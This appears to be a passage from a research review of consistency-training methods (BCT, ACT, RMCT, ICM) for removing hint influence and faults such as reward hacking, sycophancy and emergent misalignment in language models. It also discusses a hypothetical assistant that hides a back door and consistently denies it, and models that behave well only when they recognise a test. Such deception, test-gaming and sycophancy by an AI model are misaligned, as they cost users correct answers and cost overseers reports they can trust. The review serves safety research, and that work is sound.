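They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B to resist one kind of hint, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models with six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. To detect hidden influence, they counted how often responses mentioned the hint when adding it had switched the model to the suggested answer. After BCT, both models mentioned hints much less often, including kinds that weren't in training.

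Chance might explain the drop in mentions of the hint. The researchers sampled only one response with the hint and one without, so some answers switched by chance. If BCT removes most of the hint's real influence, chance accounts for more of the remaining switches, and in those cases there is no influence to mention. But this can't explain the result for GPT OSS, because BCT didn't significantly reduce its average rate of switching on the five untrained kinds of hint, and mentions still fell substantially.

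Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), rewards only the outcome. The model answers each question many times with the hint and many times without it. Let p be the share of answers that match the suggestion when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Each response to the wrapped prompt gets the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. Responses that follow the hint then get −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and the others get 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero. The rest of the response has no direct effect on the reward, so the model is free to discuss the hint.

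RMCT reduced switching less than BCT did on the kind of hint used in training. On the other five kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama, and RMCT did better with GPT OSS. RMCT didn't significantly reduce mentions of any untrained kind of hint in either model, though GPT OSS mentioned the trained kind less often. Imran and colleagues caution that rewarding outcomes can still shape the reasoning indirectly, for example if responses that mention the hint also tend to follow it.

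RMCT worked with 64 questions, while BCT needed about 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total, four times as many as the 4,096 examples in the BCT run. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, RMCT with Llama depended less than the other methods on where the hint appeared, but it was no better at keeping the benefit of correct hints.

Rate matching also works when no clean prompt exists. Some influences, such as signs that a conversation is a test, may run through the whole text, so a developer can't easily delete them. RMCT can instead pull the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average. The developer then doesn't have to decide which version is clean, but training no longer has the good example that BCT and ACT rely on. If a model misbehaves 90% of the time on two versions and 30% on a third, training towards the 70% average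 would make it misbehave more often on the third.

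## Applying consistency training to a misaligned model

In consistency training, the model supplies its own targets, so the targets can contain the model's faults. If a model agrees with the user however a question is worded, its answers are already consistent, and training on them may make this sycophancy more frequent.

Africa and Mani of AISI tested this on 108 model organisms and published the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.

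### Four faults and seven methods

The researchers took five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. They made separate versions of each model with each of four faults, using five random seeds for the smaller models and one for the larger. This produced 4 × (5 × 5 + 2) = 108 faulty models.

| Fault | Training that produced it | Test | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks | 24 tasks, such as choosing between strict and lenient graders | 76% |
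| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | Risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 maths exercises in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar exercises in which the user is wrong | 78% |
| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant clue) | Restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" only when they are positive | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40% |

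The sycophancy training contained no wrong answers. The models learned to confirm whatever the user proposed, apparently because the user was always right in training.

Each experiment had three phases:

1. Fine-tune a model to produce the fault.
2. Have the faulty model write pseudo-labels for new prompts, using a consistency method.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on those pseudo-labels and measure the fault again.

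Five of the seven methods make pseudo-labels in this way:

- Self-Confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse-Decoding generates three responses by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-View Consistency keeps a plain answer only if it agrees with a step-by-step version or a structured one.
- Self-Refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
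- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own response from 0 to 5, then trains on the response with the score in front.

The other two are BCT and ACT, which train on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.

### When choosing the best sample makes a model worse

Self-Confidence keeps whichever response has the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect on misconduct depends on whether higher-scoring responses are more often bad.

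For a given prompt, let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, the best-scoring of k independent samples is at least as likely to show the fault as a single random sample, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η never rises as s rises, the best-scoring sample is at most as likely to show the fault as a single random sample, and increasing k never raises that probability.

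The proof has three steps. The highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, because all k samples must be at or below a value t for the highest to be:

P(highest ≤ t) = P(S ≤ t)ᵏ ≤ P(S ≤ t)

The choice depends only on the scores, so given the highest score, the chosen response shows the fault with probability η(highest). If η never falls as the score rises, its average over these higher scores is at least as large as its average over ordinary ones.

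For example, suppose half of all responses score high, and misconduct occurs in 40% of these and 20% of the rest. A single random sample then shows misconduct 30% of the time. With three samples, the chosen one scores high unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The rate becomes

⅞ × 40% + ⅛ × 20% = 37.5%

If misconduct is instead 20% among the high scorers and 40% among the rest, the rate falls to 22.5%.

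| Samples per prompt | High scorers worse | High scorers better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 20.1% |

Extra samples soon stop mattering, because the rate can't go beyond that of the high scorers themselves.

This result applies to the pseudo-labels, and a model trained on them may behave differently on new prompts. Only Self-Confidence fits the result's assumptions exactly. Diverse-Decoding doesn't draw its candidates independently from one distribution, and Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, as run in the main experiments, don't choose among candidates.

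### Reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose

The table counts the runs in which each fault became rarer, then gives average changes in percentage points for the smaller models.

| Fault | Runs with a fall | Five pseudo-label methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
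| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

These counts add up to 682 runs. The paper's text gives 602, apparently because it includes only 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, when there were 80 of each.

The effects varied a lot around these averages. Much of the fall in reward hacking came from Diverse-Decoding, which reduced it by 27.7 points, while three of the other pseudo-label methods reduced it by less than three points each. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best of the five methods reduced it by only 0.7 points. Spurious correlations look stable on average partly because ACT and BCT moved them in opposite directions.

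The last row doesn't mean that sycophancy rose in the other 131 runs, because some may have shown no change. Some of the models may have agreed with nearly every wrong answer before consistency training, leaving little room for a rise. The significance tests also treat the runs as independent, although the same faulty model appears in several of them. The average increases still suggest that sycophancy tended to grow, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about one in 65 billion implies.

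The large effects of ACT and BCT call for even more caution, because after training these models scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may well stop gaming tests without becoming better aligned. It is hard to tell how much consistency training damaged the models' abilities, because the paper's tables conflict. The same 482 runs of the pseudo-label methods average about 52% on MMLU when grouped by method and about 33% when grouped by model.

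The pattern also changed with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, so the cheating persists through the consistency step. With a single seed for each of the two models, this is only weak evidence that small-model results may not carry over to larger models.

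Instruction tuning seemed to protect against sycophancy. The five pseudo-label methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version.

Consistency training can also reduce one fault while making another worse. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Higher scores mean more harmful compliance, although an appendix describes the rise as an improvement in safety. Garbled answers also score near zero on this kind of test, so some of the rise could come from the models recovering fluency.

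In the emergent misalignment experiments, consistency training mainly removed borderline responses. The researchers had GPT-4o score responses from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and counted those below 30 as misaligned. In a reanalysis of 75 runs, the share of responses scoring below 40 fell by 6.7 percentage points, but the share scoring below 20 fell by only 1.6.

### Retraining matters more than selection

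Scores and misconduct were mostly not clearly related, as they should be if choosing the highest-scoring response caused these changes. In one typical case, the misconduct rate ranged only from 47% to 56% across tenths of the score distribution, so picking the highest-scoring responses could change the rate by about five percentage points at most.

The paper finds one clear relationship, for reward hacking in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the highest-scoring responses showed less misconduct. The proposition therefore predicts a fall in reward hacking, and it did fall in this model, by 14.9 points. The researchers seem to get the relationship's direction wrong, because they call it consistent with the rise they saw in the 70-billion-parameter models.

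Africa and Mani think the main cause is distributional shift, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. Depending on the method, the pseudo-labels are drafts the model has revised, responses built from the most probable tokens, or responses with a score attached, and all of them stop at 256 tokens. By contrast, training a model on unselected random samples of its own output should, on average, change nothing.

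Two experiments support this explanation. One varied the number of candidates per prompt from 1 to 16. A single candidate reduced reward hacking about as much as several did, even though it leaves nothing to select. With Self-Confidence, for example, reward hacking fell by 17.1% with one candidate and 19.5% with four. These percentages seem to be relative to a starting count of only 41 responses out of 180 (22.78%), since nearly every reported change is a multiple of 1/41. The difference between one candidate and four would then be a single response.

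The other experiment used greedy self-training, which involves no selection or consistency check. The model writes one response to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and then trains on that response. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20. This is the best evidence that retraining alone can reduce both.

Greedy self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged on average (−0.7 points), so the researchers conclude that scoring and selection make sycophancy worse. This conclusion is less well supported. The largest increases among the pseudo-label methods came from Self-Refinement (+7.8) and Self-Rewarding (+6.0), which did not choose among candidates, whereas Diverse-Decoding, which did, reduced sycophancy slightly. Revising or scoring an answer may encourage agreement through something other than selection. When an outside reward model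 chose the responses, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

The source of the labels also mattered. Replacing half of the pseudo-labels with ones from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the fault doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using a 70-billion-parameter model instead shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. Nobody has explained why the stronger model's labels would help less. The two starting figures differ by more than five points, even though both describe the same condition, with no labels replaced.

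### Stable and unstable faults

Reward hacking and sycophancy began at almost the same rate, 76% and 78%, but moved in opposite directions, so their initial frequency can't explain the difference. Africa and Mani propose that the direction depends on how uniform the behaviour is. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely, from repeating a question to raise a count to guessing the test cases.

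To measure this, the researchers compared the pseudo-labels that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 produced for the same prompts. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

The comparison is confounded because the sycophancy prompts are all about greatest common divisors, whereas the reward-hacking prompts cover several kinds of task. Two models would probably answer the sycophancy prompts similarly whether or not they were sycophantic. Agreement between two models of different sizes is also only a rough guide to how stable a fault is within one model. A better test would measure each fault across several wordings of each prompt before training, then check whether the most stable faults grew.

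Gautam and colleagues, including Africa, give a clearer example of an unstable fault. They fine-tuned three assistants on harmful data, using prompts that began with an instruction describing the bad behaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, ties the fault to the instruction, so the model behaves well when the instruction is absent. They then used BCT to train the model to respond to prompts with the instruction as it did to prompts without it.

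In all three models, misconduct fell almost to zero when the instruction was present and stayed near zero when it was absent. It also fell for paraphrases of the instruction and indirect references to it. So consistency training can repair a misaligned model if the model behaves well under some known condition and the trainer takes the targets from that condition. Taking them from responses given with the instruction present would have spread the misconduct to prompts without it.

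### Why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy elsewhere

BCT and ACT generally reduced sycophancy in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues and by Gautam and colleagues, but tended to increase it in those by Africa and Mani. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Earlier tests of BCT and ACT | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Ordinary assistants | Models trained to confirm users' answers |
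| Clean prompt | The same question without the hint | A differently worded question without the user's answer |
| Measure | How often the model picks or avoids the suggested option | Whether a judge says the model agreed with the user or corrected them |

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the starting model. Ordinary assistants mostly respond well to clean prompts, so training copies good behaviour. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and they say that these models' responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

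This is plausible in general but doesn't fit their published example, in which the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. That prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so even a wrong response would hardly be sycophantic. Learning to copy a correct answer to it should help the model resist a user who suggests 14.

The implementation may be a better explanation. In earlier work, the wrapped prompt contained the clean question word for word. In this example, the two prompts are worded differently throughout, so ACT has very little shared text to match. An appendix describes BCT as matching predictions at overlapping positions near the end of the two prompts, although the main text describes ordinary fine-tuning on the clean response. Matching positions that hold unrelated words could damage a model, and these models scored near chance on MMLU, while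 Irpan and colleagues' models kept nearly all of their accuracy.

The measure could also make a damaged model look sycophantic, because the judge, GPT-4o, had to answer either "AGREED" or "CORRECTED" and had no category for a confused response.

The starting model probably matters, since the pseudo-label methods increased sycophancy in the base Llama but not in the instruction-tuned one. However, that comparison didn't include BCT or ACT. To settle the question, someone would need to run the same implementation on both ordinary and sycophantic models, with the same prompts and measure.

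### Bad starting labels and a bad starting model

AISI asks whether training with ICM can remove a model's initial misalignment. Wen and colleagues found that ICM lost only a moderate amount of accuracy when it started from entirely wrong labels. But the model in their test was sound, and it gradually replaced the wrong labels with ones to which it assigned higher probability. A misaligned model may replace good labels with bad ones through the same process.

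An example from their paper shows the difficulty. It has four claims about which behaviour is more harmless, and the only rule is that a claim and its reverse can't both be true. The last column adds an imaginary model that treats dishonesty as harmless.

| Claim | Labels from a sound model | Labels from the misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | true | false |
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | false | true |
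| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | true | false |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | false | true |

Neither set of labels breaks the rule. ICM's score measures how well the model in use can predict the labels, so the misaligned model could give its own set as high a score as the aligned model gives the correct set.

Wen and colleagues apply ICM to base models. This offers some protection, because sycophancy and reward hacking often arise in later training, but it does not protect against faults learned in pretraining. Canavan and colleagues warn that even when the model is not misaligned, a label-free method can go wrong if a human error is more salient than the truth.

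Africa and Mani's results are relevant to AISI's question but don't answer it. They didn't test ICM, and the faults they studied were habits produced by about 20 to 3,000 examples. The training included nothing to make the model resist correction, whereas AISI's question is about an adversarial starting point, which might include such resistance.

### Could belief propagation separate good from bad solutions?

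AISI also asks how ICM relates to Bayesian methods such as belief propagation, and whether these methods could distinguish aligned optima from misaligned ones. An optimum here is a set of answers that scores better than any similar set, and a model may have several.

Belief propagation calculates probabilities in a network of linked statements. Each statement sends its neighbours a message summarising the evidence from the rest of the network, the neighbours update their messages, and this repeats until the values stop changing. ICM also predicts each label from the others, but it gives every example a definite label and returns only one set of labels.

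Suppose a model has two coherent sets of answers, one honest and one deceptive, and the deceptive set is three bits more coherent. If probability doubles with each bit of coherence, as in Qiu and colleagues' theory with β = 1, the deceptive set is eight times as probable, with 89% against 11% for the honest set. A search for the most coherent set returns only the deceptive one. A method that kept both would show where they disagree, so a person could learn a great deal by checking just one of those questions.

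Belief propagation wouldn't do this automatically. It gives a probability for each statement, and a probability of 89% looks the same whether the doubt comes from a rival set or from ordinary uncertainty about that question. If the network contains loops, the calculation is approximate and can give different results from different starting points. Running it from many starting points might uncover both sets.

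Even then, the calculation would not show which set is honest. That requires outside information, such as a few trusted answers. The probabilities also come from the model, and a badly misaligned model might assign the honest set such a low probability that no practical number of runs would find it.

### A consistent deceiver

Africa and Mani studied faults that are habits. A harder case is a model that gives false answers strategically and keeps them consistent. Suppose a coding assistant has hidden a back door in a program and denies it when asked. Its answers agree across rewordings, negations and combined claims, so the checks find no contradiction. Africa and Mani didn't test such deception, but they expect it to be coherent. If so, their hypothesis implies that consistency training would tend to strengthen it.

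Pres and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more inputs and more kinds of evaluation. To maintain a denial, the assistant must also misdescribe what certain lines of code do, which connections the program opens and why a file is larger than expected. A deceptive model has to work out what each lie implies for all the others, while an honest one can answer from what it knows.

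They also propose comparing a model's behaviour with its own account of that behaviour. If the model says it approved a program because the tests passed, a developer can give it a version of the program that fails the tests. If the model approves that version too, the stated reason wasn't the real one. In another check, the developer asks the model to write a prompt that would make it break a rule, then tries the prompt on the same model.

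There is good reason to doubt that this would be enough, because a deceptive model can tell the truth about almost everything and lie only where the lie has few checkable consequences. For example, a developer can expose a lie about a back door by inspecting the code, but may never see the behaviour that would contradict a lie about what the model would do if nobody were watching. Pres and colleagues themselves accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and that plausible explanations easily persuade people.

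Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use would be more informative. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a developer could treat the test as the clean prompt and train the model to behave the same way in real use, much as BCT removed the fault tied to an instruction. But this requires prompts that the model takes for real use. If it recognises those as tests too, it behaves well on both sets of prompts, so the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the model.

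Both sides rely on plausible arguments, since Pres and colleagues report no experiment that tests the question. The answer may also depend on whether developers use contradictions to detect deception or to train against it. A contradiction found in an audit is evidence that something is wrong. Once training penalises contradictions, the model can remove them either by becoming honest or by lying more carefully, and the loss is the same in both cases. Keeping some checks out of training would at least preserve a test that the model hasn't learned to pass.
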